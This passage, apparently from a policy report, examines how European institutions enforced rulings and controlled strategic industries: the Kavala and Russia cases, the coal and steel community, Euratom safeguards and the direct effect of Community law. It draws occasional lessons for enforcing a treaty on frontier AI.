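The Committee has repeatedly set deadlines in Kavala's case. In June 2026 it urged Türkiye's Constitutional Court to decide the case by the end of August, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe renews call for release of Demirtaş, Yüksekdağ and Kavala* (2026). The Council of Europe's *H46-39 Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)* (2026), a decision of 16 September, gave Türkiye until 14 October to explain how it would free him. On 13 October an Istanbul court refused to free him, and a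 month later another court upheld the refusal, as Bianet reported.

The Istanbul judges argued that Kavala should have waited for the Constitutional Court before going to Strasbourg, although the Grand Chamber had already rejected that argument in his case. According to Bianet, they also held that any other view would let an international court interfere with a sovereign state's judicial power. On 30 October the Committee criticised the refusal and asked for information in time for its December meeting, according to *Туреччина не буде звільняти активіста Осману Кавалу всупереч рішенню ЄСПЛ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The Committee has said it will consider further action by then.

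So the procedure has produced one release and one continuing refusal. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has personally vowed not to free Kavala while in office, which may be why a second judgment had so little effect on Türkiye. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2026), a statement issued with other rights groups, also blames the Council of Europe for failing to take meaningful action.

The Committee's remaining option is to suspend or expel the country under the Council of Europe's Statute. Expulsion would punish the government, but it would also leave everyone in Türkiye, including Kavala, without access to the Court. Turkish officials know this, and Mehmet Uçum, Erdoğan's chief legal adviser, responded to the August judgment by suggesting that Türkiye might have to reconsider being a party to the Convention, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *تركيا ترفض قراراً جديداً للمحكمة الأوروبية لحقوق الإنسان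 بالإفراج عن كافالا*.

Almost seven years have passed since the court first ordered Kavala's release. A rule on frontier AI would be ineffective if enforcement took that long, because a developer can train several generations of models in that time.

### Greece and Russia leave

A state can also escape judgments on its future conduct by leaving the Convention. It can withdraw on six months' notice once it has been a party for five years, but it remains answerable for what it did before the withdrawal took effect.

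Greece was the first state to leave the Council of Europe. Army officers seized power there in April 1967, and within months Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had complained to the European Commission of Human Rights. The Commission gathered evidence that the regime was torturing its opponents. On 12 December 1969, as the Committee of Ministers prepared to vote on suspending Greece, the Greek foreign minister announced that the country was leaving. The regime also withdrew from the Convention. Greece rejoined both in November 1974, after the regime collapsed over its failed intervention in Cyprus.

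The Greek case partly supports the founders' hopes of 1950. The complaint gave the regime's opponents an authoritative record of torture, and democratic politicians brought Greece back into the Council of Europe as soon as they could. But the complaint did not remove the officers from power, and for more than four years Greeks could not turn to Strasbourg for help against the government they most needed protection from.

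Russia announced its withdrawal from the Council of Europe on 15 March 2022, the day before the Committee of Ministers expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. The Convention stopped covering Russia's conduct on 16 September 2022, although the Court still decides cases about earlier events. Russia has stopped communicating with the Council of Europe about the judgments. The Committee closed 133 Russian cases in 2021, three in 2022 and none in the next three years. It had 3,025 Russian cases pending at the end of 2025, almost 44% of its caseload. The Council of Europe puts Russia's unpaid compensation at more than €3 billion.

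Russia was never a model member, but while it wanted to stay, it paid applicants and completed some reforms, and some of its cases were closed. After its membership ended in 2022, the Court lost almost all its influence over what Russia did. The Court could still establish facts, and in 2025 it held Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

### Governments press the Court together

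A government that disobeys a judgment or leaves the Convention is visibly in the wrong. It can avoid this by joining other governments in arguing that the judges should interpret the Convention differently. In May 2025 the leaders of nine states, led by Denmark and Italy, complained in an open letter that the Court's interpretation made it too hard to expel foreigners who had committed crimes. The other signatories were Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland.

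Ministers discussed the complaint at a conference in Strasbourg in December 2025. On 15 May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 member states adopted the Chişinău Declaration by consensus in the Moldovan capital. Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău political declaration* finds the declaration's opening much warmer towards the Convention than the letter of the nine.

Kanstinger (2026) summarises the declaration's main points in *Committee of Ministers*. The ministers accept that the ban on torture and inhuman treatment is absolute, but they want the threshold for inhuman treatment to stay "high and constant" so that it does not needlessly obstruct expulsions. They say that when a convicted foreigner relies on the right to family life, national authorities have a margin of appreciation in weighing that right against public safety. When a hostile state pushes migrants across a border to put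 pressure on its neighbour (the instrumentalisation of migration), the migrants keep their rights, but the ministers consider the hostile state's role relevant to whether the neighbour has broken the Convention. The declaration also allows for "return hubs" in third countries, provided that governments still meet their Convention duties.

Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, concludes that the declaration changes nothing legally, since it neither creates duties nor amends a treaty. Changing the Convention itself is slow because every party must ratify a protocol. After a similar declaration at Brighton in 2012, governments agreed to mention the margin of appreciation in the Convention's preamble, but the change took effect only in 2021.

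The declaration can still influence how judges read the existing text. Under the general law of treaties, courts must take account of later agreements between the parties about what a treaty means, and a statement by all 46 governments at least resembles one. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog on the Court, accepts that such declarations can affect interpretation, but adds that the Court ultimately decides how much weight they carry. The declaration may have an effect sooner in national courts and immigration offices, where officials decide most expulsion cases and may now feel safer ruling against the migrant.

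Supporters regard the declaration as a defence of the system. Alain Berset, the Secretary General, told the Council of Europe that it was a very strong signal of support for the Convention and the Court. He has some grounds for saying so, because in the text the Council of Europe's ministers reaffirm the Court's independence and the unconditional duty to obey its judgments, and accept that the margin of appreciation does not exempt states from the Convention. But Türkiye joined the consensus while it was holding Kavala, so a government's endorsement of the text is weak evidence of what it will do.

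Critics see the declaration as an attempt to pressure the Court's judges. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court* notes that the declaration does not bind the judges but encourages them to follow it. Verfassungsblog (2026), a German site on constitutional law, interprets the passage on inhuman treatment as an implicit request to narrow the ban on it in cases involving migrants. Anadolu's *Rights groups warn Europe migration declaration could weaken protections* reports that Judith Sunderland of Human Rights Watch said governments were deliberately attacking the Court's integrity.

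Both readings fit the text, because governments that meant to leave would have little reason to bargain over how the Court interprets the Convention. The declaration still puts pressure on the judges, who know that the system depends on the governments that signed it. Those governments pay for the Court and supervise how its judgments are carried out. The judges have some protection because they serve nine-year terms and cannot seek a second.

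An early test came on 24 November 2026, when the Grand Chamber delivered judgments in three cases against Poland, Latvia and Lithuania about migrants at the border with Belarus. *On Instrumentalizing Migration* (Heri, 2026) notes that lawyers had keenly awaited these judgments since the declaration. The question is whether the judges let a hostile state's tactics reduce what the receiving country owes to each migrant.

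## Coal, steel, defence and nuclear material: control of strategic industries

The European Court of Human Rights rules on what governments have done to people, usually years later, and cannot inspect a factory or tell a company how much to produce. In the 1950s Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed treaties to create common bodies that could do such things in industries that mattered in war. The European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952, and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1958. The European Defence Community never came into being, because the French parliament refused to approve it.

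### The bargain over German coal and steel

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority that other countries could join. Armies needed steel, steelmakers needed coal, and much of western Europe's best coal lay in West Germany's Ruhr. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, describe the plan as an answer to the fear that Germany would use its dominance in the two industries to harm European reconstruction or build another war machine. They add that Jean Monnet, the plan's chief architect, also wanted to shore up France's own economic planning by extending it to Europe.

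In accepting Schuman's plan, Chancellor Adenauer was mostly giving up powers that his government did not yet have. The Allies limited West Germany's steel output, and since 1949 an International Authority for the Ruhr had decided how much of the region's coal went abroad. The plan would replace these one-sided controls with ones that applied equally to French and German firms.

France gave up real control over its own mines and steelworks, but a shared authority offered it lasting access to Ruhr coal and a say over German steel. The Americans wanted German industry to recover, so France could not expect to restrict it for much longer. Monnet also wanted to break up the big Ruhr companies, partly by making steel firms sell their coal mines, and he needed the help of John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, to do this.

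The United Kingdom stayed out because France had asked every participant to accept the principle of a supranational body before the talks began, and the British government refused.

### What the High Authority could demand of firms

The Community's executive, the High Authority, had nine members, who served for six years and decided by majority. No more than two could come from the same country. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) barred members from taking instructions from any government, and the governments promised not to try to influence them.

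The High Authority could tax coal and steel production directly, so it did not depend on national contributions. The levy could not exceed 1% of the products' average value unless two-thirds of the Council of national ministers approved a higher rate.

The High Authority could also demand information from firms and send officials to verify it, with the same powers as the host country's tax inspectors. A firm that withheld information or knowingly gave false answers risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the violation continued. National authorities had to enforce these fines. They could check that a decision was authentic but not whether it was right, and only the Community's Court could suspend it.

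The High Authority could require firms to submit their investment plans before they built anything, although normally it could only give an opinion on them. If a plan depended on subsidies or protection that the treaty prohibited, the High Authority could restrict the firm to financing it with its own money. Most mergers needed the High Authority's permission, and it could order companies that had merged illegally to separate.

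The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had less power over governments than over companies. If a state broke the treaty, the High Authority could set a deadline for it to comply, and the state could appeal to the Court. After that, the High Authority could withhold payments from the state or let the other members take countermeasures, but only if two-thirds of the Council agreed. The treaty ran for fifty years and had no exit clause.

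In its early years the High Authority used many of these powers. It opened the common market for coal in February 1953 and for steel that May. It collected the levy at rates below the ceiling, and in 1954 it borrowed $100 million from the United States government to lend to firms. It was more cautious with the cartel that sold the Ruhr's coal. In 1956 it had three agencies replace the single sales organisation, but they kept working closely together.

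### The coal crisis of 1958–59

The treaty set different rules for shortages and surpluses. In a serious shortage, the ministers could share out coal and steel by unanimous vote, and if they could not agree, the High Authority divided the supplies among the states. In a slump, the High Authority could impose production quotas, with fines up to the value of any excess production. But it first had to find that there was a "manifest crisis" and get the Council's consent, which normally meant a majority of ministers that included France or West Germany. A deadlock among ministers therefore let the High Authority allocate supplies in a shortage but prevented it from imposing quotas in a slump.

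The Community's founders had experienced coal shortages, but by the late 1950s Europe had too much coal. According to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997), even the most competitive Ruhr coal went unsold because oil was cheap and lower Atlantic freight rates let in low-cost American coal. Stocks at the mines rose from 7 million tonnes in 1957 to 22 million in 1958.

The governments wanted different remedies. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported that Belgium had largely ignored the High Authority's pleas to modernise its mines and close marginal ones, and was now desperate for the Authority to act. Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, preferred tariffs on imported coal and higher taxes on other fuels. Italy and Luxembourg wanted to go on buying cheap American coal. The French hinted that they might disobey an order to cut production, because the cuts would put French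 miners out of work to help Belgium.

On 14 May 1959 the Council refused to let the High Authority declare a manifest crisis. CVCE writes that all six governments opposed direct intervention, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that Belgium helped prompt the proposal. A *Le Monde* headline from that week, listed in CVCE's *The Special Council of Ministers (4-14 May 1959)*, named only France, Germany and Italy as rejecting the plan.

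The High Authority resorted to separate measures for each country. It regulated the Belgian market, allowed Belgium to subsidise coal while closing its least profitable pits, and helped support miners who lost their jobs. Its standing suffered, and France had already become less willing to accept supranational power after Charles de Gaulle returned to office in 1958.

The quota power did eventually work. In October 1980 the governments let the European Commission, which had taken over from the High Authority in 1967, declare a manifest crisis in steel, and compulsory quotas lasted in some form until 1988. The governments probably agreed this time because steelmakers across the Community were in trouble at the same time, whereas in 1959 some members were benefiting from the cheap coal that was ruining others. An AI treaty that required a fresh vote before anyone could order a pause in training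 would have the same weakness, because a pause would hurt some states far more than others.

### The European Defence Community

The next plan would have extended common control to armies. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend western Europe. France did not want a German army so soon after the German occupation. In October 1950 its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army in which German soldiers would serve under common command. The six governments signed a treaty to create it in Paris on 27 May 1952.

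The treaty provided for common forces with one uniform, a shared budget and a nine-member executive, the Commissariat, which resembled the High Authority. Soldiers would serve in national units of roughly 13,000 men, grouped into army corps of mixed nationality. In wartime, NATO, the Western military alliance, would command the force. France could keep separate forces for its overseas territories, but West Germany would have no army outside the common one. Ministers kept control of the largest decisions, including the size of the budget, and had to make them unanimously.

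The European Defence Community treaty controlled industry more strictly than the coal and steel treaty did. Article 107 prohibited producing, importing or exporting war material, making prototypes, and carrying out technical research on weapons without a licence from the Commissariat. A government would therefore have needed a common body's permission before its own laboratories could develop a new weapon. Few international agreements have tried to control a military technology at the research stage, and this one never took effect.

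By the summer of 1954 West Germany and the three Benelux countries had approved the treaty, and Italy was waiting for France. Pierre Mendès France, who had become prime minister in June, asked the other five governments for changes and failed to get them. He then put the treaty to the National Assembly without making the vote a matter of confidence in his government. On 30 August the deputies voted by 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate, so they never voted on the treaty itself.

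The opponents had little else in common. Communists rejected an alliance aimed at the Soviet Union, while Gaullists refused to merge most of the French army into a European one. Many others, including about half of the Socialists, feared German rearmament in any form or disliked a military union with Germany that Britain would not join. Because France had sent much of its army to Indochina, German troops might also have outnumbered French ones in the common force.

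By then the danger that had produced the plan also seemed smaller, since Stalin had died and the fighting in Korea had stopped. American pressure did not make up for this, even though John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had threatened in December 1953 an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the treaty failed.

West Germany rearmed anyway, joining NATO in May 1955 and forming the national army that Pleven had set out to prevent. As part of the settlement, it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory.

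### Euratom's safeguards

Monnet turned next to nuclear energy. Wolf, in *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration*, notes that Monnet strongly preferred Euratom to the European Economic Community, the general common market that the six agreed to create on the same day in 1957. He thought cooperation in a single technical field was more promising, and he and others expected nuclear power to solve Europe's energy problems.

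Euratom's most intrusive powers are its safeguards, the checks on what happens to nuclear material. Under Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the European Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts ores or nuclear material from their declared use. This aim is narrower than disarmament, because the Commission checks whether the declaration is true and does not judge whether the use is desirable.

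Anyone who sets up or runs a plant that produces, separates or uses nuclear material must tell the Commission its basic technical characteristics (Article 78). The Commission must also approve the chemical methods used to reprocess spent fuel, a step that can yield plutonium. Operators must keep records that account for all the material they use, produce or transport (Article 79). The Commission can require them to deposit surplus fissile material in stores that it supervises (Article 80).

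Commission inspectors check these records on site. Under Article 81, the Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before later ones. The inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need to see. National officials may accompany them but must not delay them.

If someone refuses an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The state must then make sure the inspectors get in.

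Article 83 lists four sanctions on firms, from mildest to most severe: a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators, and the removal of some or all of the firm's nuclear material. It does not provide for fines. The Commission and the state concerned must agree on the administrators, and an appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise. The Commission can also give the state a deadline to end an infringement. If the state misses it, the Commission can go straight to the Court without the preliminary steps usual in EU law.

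Article 86 makes the Community the owner of all special fissile material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) that is subject to the safeguards. This ownership has limited practical effect, because whoever lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use it, so a power company can burn the fuel it bought. The rule was less unusual at the time than it looks now, since American law also barred private ownership of such material until 1964.

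### Administrators at a fuel plant

The European Commission used one of the harsher sanctions after a mistake at a fuel factory in Lingen, in north-western Germany. According to the *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), workers at the company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, left a pallet next to the store for empty containers on 8 May 1990 and forgot about it. Three boxes on the pallet still held about 147 kg of low-enriched uranium material.

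Three days later another employee, assuming the containers were empty, replaced their radiation labels with "empty" labels and loaded them for shipment to the company's American parent. An ordinary goods lorry took them to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle. On 15 May staff at the parent's plant in Richland found the uranium during a routine radiation check. The German company informed the Commission the next day.

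The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the material. But the company had exported enriched uranium without notice, and its records did not show that the uranium had left, so the Commission considered a warning too mild. It placed the company under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrators could see all documents and give instructions to managers and staff. The German government agreed by letter on 15 August (European Commission, 1990), and the administrators' term began on 21 August.

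The company appealed on 6 October, arguing that it had already introduced radiation checks on outgoing containers and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. The appeal should have suspended the sanction, but the company did not object to the administrators staying. On 7 December, two weeks before the sanction was due to end, the European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) made it enforceable immediately. A less cooperative company could have kept the administrators out for about two of the four months.

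The case shows that a European body could put its own people in charge of part of a private company. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards would detect cheating, because neither the company nor Euratom had noticed the loss before the Americans found the boxes. The European Commission has rarely used Article 83 since then. One example is its *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) on the British nuclear site at Dounreay.

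### Why nuclear material is open to inspection

Nuclear material suits inspection because people can weigh and count it. Leaving aside changes inside a reactor, a plant's accounts for any period should balance:

$$M = (B + R) - (S + E)$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the start, $R$ is what the plant received, $S$ is what it shipped and $E$ is the stock that inspectors measure at the end. The remainder, $M$, is material that nobody can account for. It is rarely zero because measurements are imperfect, but a large value points to a leak, a bookkeeping error or theft.

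The annual check at Lingen in July 1990 found a difference between the books and the physical stock of about 0.1% of the total. At a plant holding 100 tonnes, the same percentage would be 100 kg, not much less than the amount of uranium flown to Seattle. Counting and sealing containers helps, because a missing container is easier to spot than a small discrepancy in weight.

The material is also scarce. Few plants can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so inspectors have few places to watch, and suppliers can attach conditions to what they sell. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Application for an export license introduced by Advanced Nuclear Fuels Corporation* certified that 62 tonnes of American uranium destined for Lingen would be subject to a 1960 cooperation agreement with the United States.

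Finally, nuclear material gives off radiation, so a routine check revealed what was in the containers even though the labels and the company's records were wrong.

Some proposals for AI treaties borrow from nuclear inspection because the chips used to train frontier AI can be counted, like nuclear material, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. A trained model is much harder to track. Someone can copy it without removing the original, so an inventory check would find nothing missing, and the copy emits nothing a detector could pick up.

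### Why military use stayed national

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty exempts from safeguards any material that is being specially processed for defence needs, or that has already been processed this way and is stored in a military establishment under an operational plan. Community ownership applies only to material under safeguards, so governments own this military material.

France had the most to lose from a stricter rule because its government was already keeping open the option of a nuclear weapon. Monnet and his allies had wanted Euratom's members to limit themselves to peaceful uses, but in July 1956 the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, assured the National Assembly that Euratom would not prevent France from building a bomb. France tested its first in February 1960, while West Germany remained bound by its 1954 promise.

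The Court later read the military exclusion broadly. The Royal Navy had operated a small training and research reactor called Jason in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996. The Commission took the United Kingdom to the Court for not supplying data on its plans to dispose of the reactor's radioactive waste. Article 37 requires this data so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate another member state. The Commission argued that people needed protection from radiation whether the source was civil or military. France supported the United Kingdom, according to InforMEA's *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2005).

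The Court ruled for the United Kingdom in April 2005. According to InforMEA's summary, it noted that the European Economic Community's treaty, signed on the same day as Euratom's, contained exceptions to protect national defence interests. The Euratom treaty had no such general exceptions, and the Court concluded that the drafters had never meant it to cover military activities.

Article 84 has a practical purpose even on the Court's reading that military material is outside the treaty, because it marks the point at which inspectors can no longer check material from the civil system. This answers an objection the Commission could raise, that the article would hardly be necessary on that reading. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Court left open whether the Commission could seek the information under another power, with the Council's support.

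Euratom's defence exemption would be hard to apply to AI, because the same model can serve civilian and military users. Nuclear material intended for defence leaves Euratom's safeguards at a physical stage of processing. AI has no equivalent stage, and a government could try to shield a developer from the rules by declaring its training run a defence project.

### Outside pressure, shortage and the recent war

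The United States backed all three plans, but its support did not decide whether they succeeded. It had the most influence where it controlled something a member needed. In 1950–51 it was one of the occupying powers in West Germany, and later it supplied Euratom's members with enriched uranium. French deputies decided whether to accept the European army, and Dulles's threat gave them no strong reason to change their votes if they expected the Americans to keep defending Europe anyway.

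Energy shortages helped governments to agree but did not keep them united. France wanted secure coal supplies in 1950, but by 1959 cheap coal and oil had divided the members. Euratom also began amid fears about energy, because the Suez crisis of 1956 had interrupted oil deliveries. Those fears soon faded, and nuclear power did not transform Europe as Monnet had hoped. Wolf reports that governments disagree so strongly about nuclear energy that they have never changed the substance of the treaty, and that some observers call Euratom the "failed Community". But Euratom's inspections continued, because governments still had reason to know where their neighbours' nuclear material was.

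After the Second World War, fear of Germany led France to propose a common authority over coal and steel, but it also led French deputies to reject a treaty that would have rearmed Germany. France's strength relative to Germany helps explain the difference. Germany was ahead in coal, so common control gave France influence over a stronger neighbour. But France had an army and Germany did not, so France had more to give up in defence. France was also ahead in nuclear technology, where it accepted inspection of civil material but kept its weapons programme outside the inspections.

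## How national courts made European Community law binding

The 1957 treaty that created the European Economic Community (EEC) gave the European Commission no inspectors to send into ministries that broke the rules. The Commission or another member state could sue a government that broke them before the Court of Justice, but until 1993 the Court could only rule that it had done so. The Court also made the treaty enforceable through private lawsuits in ordinary national courts. Governments had not planned this, and several argued against it at the time.

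### A customs bill in the Netherlands

On 9 September 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported ureaformaldehyde, a resin used in glue, from West Germany. Customs charged an 8% duty. Article 12 of the EEC treaty banned member states from raising duties on each other's goods, and the firm argued that the rate had been 3% when the treaty took effect in January 1958. The Netherlands had since adopted a new tariff, agreed with Belgium and Luxembourg, that put the resin in a different category.

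A customs inspector rejected the firm's complaint in March 1961, and the firm appealed to the Tariefcommissie, the Dutch tribunal whose decisions on customs disputes were final. In August 1962 the tribunal suspended the case and sent the Court of Justice questions about Community law, a step called a preliminary reference. Any national court may do this, and a court whose decisions nobody can appeal must do it when it needs the answer. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court must follow that interpretation when it decides the case. The Tariefcommissie asked whether a private firm could rely on Article 12 in court, and whether moving a product into a more heavily taxed category counted as raising the duty.

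The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) records objections from three governments. The Dutch government argued that only the Commission or another state could bring a treaty breach before the Court, and warned that a ruling for the firm might make states less willing to cooperate. Belgium thought the case depended on a conflict between two treaties in Dutch law, which only a Dutch court could resolve. West Germany argued that Article 12 bound governments towards each other, and that a German customs law violating it would still be valid. The Commission supported the firm on the principle but thought the duty had not gone up, because Dutch officials had already been taxing the resin as glue, at 10%.

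On 5 February 1963 the Court established the rule of direct effect by deciding that individuals could rely on Article 12. It reasoned from the treaty's purpose, which was to create a common market that directly concerned the people who traded in it. It also noted that the preamble refers to peoples as well as governments, and that the reference procedure implied that people would invoke Community law before national judges. Judges could also apply Article 12 easily, because it was a clear and unconditional ban that needed no further legislation. The Court added that individuals protecting their own rights would supervise governments alongside the Commission. It also held that reclassifying a product could amount to an illegal increase, but left the Dutch tribunal to determine which rate had applied in 1958.

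*Revolutionizing European law* (Rasmussen, 2014), which reconstructs the case from Commission, government and private archives, reports that the judges voted four to three, a closer result than the judgment's confident wording suggests. The Court's adviser, the advocate general, had recommended the opposite answer. Michel Gaudet, who ran the Commission's legal service, had compared ways of enforcing the treaty and concluded that infringement proceedings alone would burden the Commission too heavily. He wanted the Court to establish both direct effect and the primacy of Community law over national law. Alberto Trabucchi, a judge in the majority, advised his colleagues to leave primacy to national courts for the moment because it would cause constitutional trouble in Italy and Germany. His memorandum is the only surviving document from the deliberations, so the other judges' reasons are less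 certain.

Lawyers still disagree about how much the Court invented. Joseph Weiler, a legal scholar, has argued that the Court could have reached the same result by ordinary methods of reading treaties. Rasmussen replies that the drafters never intended references to be used to enforce the treaty against governments. He seems right about their intentions, but the procedure they wrote made the judges' interpretation possible.

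### An electricity bill in Milan

Direct effect would be of little use if a parliament could cancel it by passing a new law. A dispute over an electricity bill for 1,925 lire brought the question of whether a parliament could do so to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Italy had nationalised its electricity industry in December 1962 and transferred the companies to a state body, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who held shares in one of the companies, refused to pay ENEL, claiming that the nationalisation violated the EEC treaty.

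According to *Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024), Gian Galeazzo Stendardi, a professor and fellow Milan lawyer who wanted to establish the primacy of Community law, urged Costa to withhold payment and then represented him. Two unpaid bills led to two lawsuits in a small-claims court. In the first, the judge consulted only the Italian Constitutional Court, which ruled in March 1964 that a later Italian law prevailed over the earlier treaty. By then, a different judge in the second case, Vittorio Emanuele Fabbri, had sent questions to both the Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

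In *Costa v ENEL*, the Italian government called the reference to the European Court of Justice "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law and so had no use for an interpretation of the treaty. The Court answered in its judgment of 15 July 1964 that member states had created a legal system of their own and permanently limited their sovereign rights in certain fields. If each parliament could override the treaty, the law would differ from country to country and the states' obligations would depend on their continued goodwill. The Court also pointed out that the treaty let states act alone in certain situations and made them apply for permission in others. Asking permission would be pointless if a state could get the same result with an ordinary law.

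Costa's victory was mostly one of principle. The Court found that only two of the four treaty articles he relied on gave him rights he could use in court, and it left Fabbri to decide whether the nationalisation had violated them. Governments have never written primacy into the articles of the treaties, but EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* lists a declaration on it attached to the Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007.

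### Disobeying Luxembourg through a national court

The European Court of Justice sends its preliminary ruling to the national judge who asked for it, and that judge applies it in a national judgment. If a customs office then refuses a refund the judge has ordered, it is disobeying its own country's court, and the importer can collect the money through the usual domestic procedures. The human rights court in Strasbourg normally hears a case only after the national courts have finished with it, so a government can cite its own judges' decision against the Strasbourg judgment. With a preliminary reference, the national judge gives the final decision after the European court has ruled.

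A national court can also defy the European Court of Justice, but another national court may overturn its decision. In the 1980s a German credit broker named Kloppenburg claimed a tax exemption under a directive that Germany had been late to implement. A regional tax court referred the question to the Court of Justice, received an answer in her favour and applied it. In 1985 Germany's highest tax court overturned that decision because it did not accept that individuals could rely on a directive. The Federal Constitutional Court quashed this ruling in 1987, holding that the highest tax court should have followed the Court of Justice's answer or referred a new question.

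Direct effect did not help people when a directive gave them rights but was too vague for a judge to apply without national legislation. A 1980 directive required states to guarantee unpaid wages when an employer became insolvent, but let them choose who would pay. Italy did nothing, even after the European Court of Justice found it in breach in 1989. In *Andrea Francovich and Others v Italian Republic* (1991), two Italian courts asked the Court whether employees could claim from the state.

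The Court said the workers could not enforce the guarantee directly, because the directive did not identify who owed the money. But they could claim damages from Italy if the directive was meant to give them rights, if its text showed what those rights were, and if Italy's failure had caused their loss. As CVCE's *EU law enforcement and remedies* explains, the state is liable whether or not the directive has direct effect. Andrea Francovich gained little, because the Court ruled in 1995 that the directive did not cover employees whose employer could not be put through collective insolvency proceedings. In 1996 the Court extended state liability to laws passed by parliaments, provided the breach was sufficiently serious.

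Private enforcement works best when a breach costs an identifiable person money, as an unlawful customs duty does. A limit on training AI models would produce few such claimants. Most people would not know that a developer had exceeded it, and those who knew might struggle to prove a loss until it was too late to prevent it. A rival developer that had obeyed the limit would be the most likely to sue. A judge could also apply a fixed ceiling on computing power much more easily than a duty to train models responsibly.

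### Why governments let it happen

Governments could have reversed these rulings by amending the treaty. *The Transformation of Europe* (Weiler, 1991) offers an explanation for why they did not, using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. The Court had closed off selective exit, in which a state remained a member but ignored the rules it disliked. But governments had gained voice in January 1966, when they agreed, after a French boycott, on an informal veto over laws that affected their very important interests. A government could accept strict enforcement of a rule if it had been able to block that rule.

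The Court decided both *Van Gend en Loos* and *Costa* before the veto existed, which is a problem for the theory but not a fatal one, because the treaty still required unanimity for many decisions until 1966. Rasmussen objects, more seriously, that governments had little strict enforcement to put up with. National courts sent few references before the mid-1970s, and administrations in France, Germany and elsewhere could ignore or contain the resulting rulings. National standards and taxes still divided markets long after the customs union was complete. Disputes over farm spending and British membership also made it nearly impossible to renegotiate the treaty, and the governments were never united in wanting to curb the Court. By the time its rulings had a large practical effect, after the Single European Act of 1986, governments wanted a working common market and could hardly be seen to reject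 its law.

In *International Cooperation and Institutional Choice* (1992), the political scientist Geoffrey Garrett argued that the Court's decisions broadly served two powerful states, France and Germany, which benefited from open markets and needed a court to catch cheating. The early cases fit this argument poorly. West Germany opposed direct effect in *Van Gend en Loos*, and French officials and judges remained deeply sceptical for decades. Both countries may have gained from the system anyway, but those gains do not explain why their own lawyers fought it.

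Garrett, Daniel Kelemen and Heiner Schulz produced a better version in 1998. They treated each case as a game in which the Court wants to extend its authority but also wants governments to obey. They therefore expected it to be more careful when a ruling would be expensive for many governments, and bolder when the treaty or earlier cases clearly supported it. One of their examples was the *Barber* ruling of 1990, which required equal treatment of men and women in workplace pensions. The Court limited how far back most claims could reach because of the enormous cost to pension schemes, and the governments then attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty to hold the Court to that limit. The Court was paying attention to governments in this case, but it was hardly taking instructions from France and Germany.

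### Why judges and litigants took part

Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli argue in *Europe Before the Court* (1993) that litigants, lawyers and national judges advanced Community law out of self-interest. An importer could use it to seek a refund, and a lawyer to earn a fee, without caring about European unity. National judges gained power because Community law let them set aside statutes that many of them could not review under their own constitutions. The European Court of Justice encouraged this by presenting decisions with large political effects as technical readings of a text, which made politicians who attacked it look as though they were attacking the rule of law.

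This explanation fits who sued and why, but it treats all national judges as having the same interest. Karen Alter showed in *Establishing the Supremacy of European Law* (2001), using mainly French and German cases, that the benefits depended on a judge's place in the hierarchy. A lower court could escape a precedent set by the court above it by referring a question to the European Court of Justice. A supreme or constitutional court already had the final say within its country and stood to lose it. In *Costa*, the European Court gave a small-claims judge an answer that the Italian Constitutional Court had refused to give. The dispute over Kloppenburg's tax also began with a lower court. France's highest administrative court did not accept the supremacy of Community law until 1989, and even then it based its decision on the French constitution.

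In *The Politics of Ghostwriting Lawyers*, the opening chapter of *The Ghostwriters*, Pavone (2022) draws on data on thousands of lawsuits, hundreds of interviews in Italy, France and Germany, and court and newspaper archives. He argues that most national judges resisted European law, even though it gave them new power, because they were overworked, had learned little about it and depended on senior judges for their careers. In his account, a small group of lawyers, many of whom had lived through the Second World War, overcame this resistance. They found clients willing to break national laws, explained the European rules to judges and often drafted the references to the European Court of Justice themselves.

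Some of their cases looked staged. Sundstrom (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Influencers*, a review of the book, describes how Italian lawyers who wanted to challenge a French tax on imported fortified wine had a case of vermouth sent to the aunt of one of them, just over the border. The Court of Justice refused to rule because the dispute was so obviously artificial. Stendardi's campaign against ENEL was more successful, perhaps because Costa at least had a real bill to dispute.

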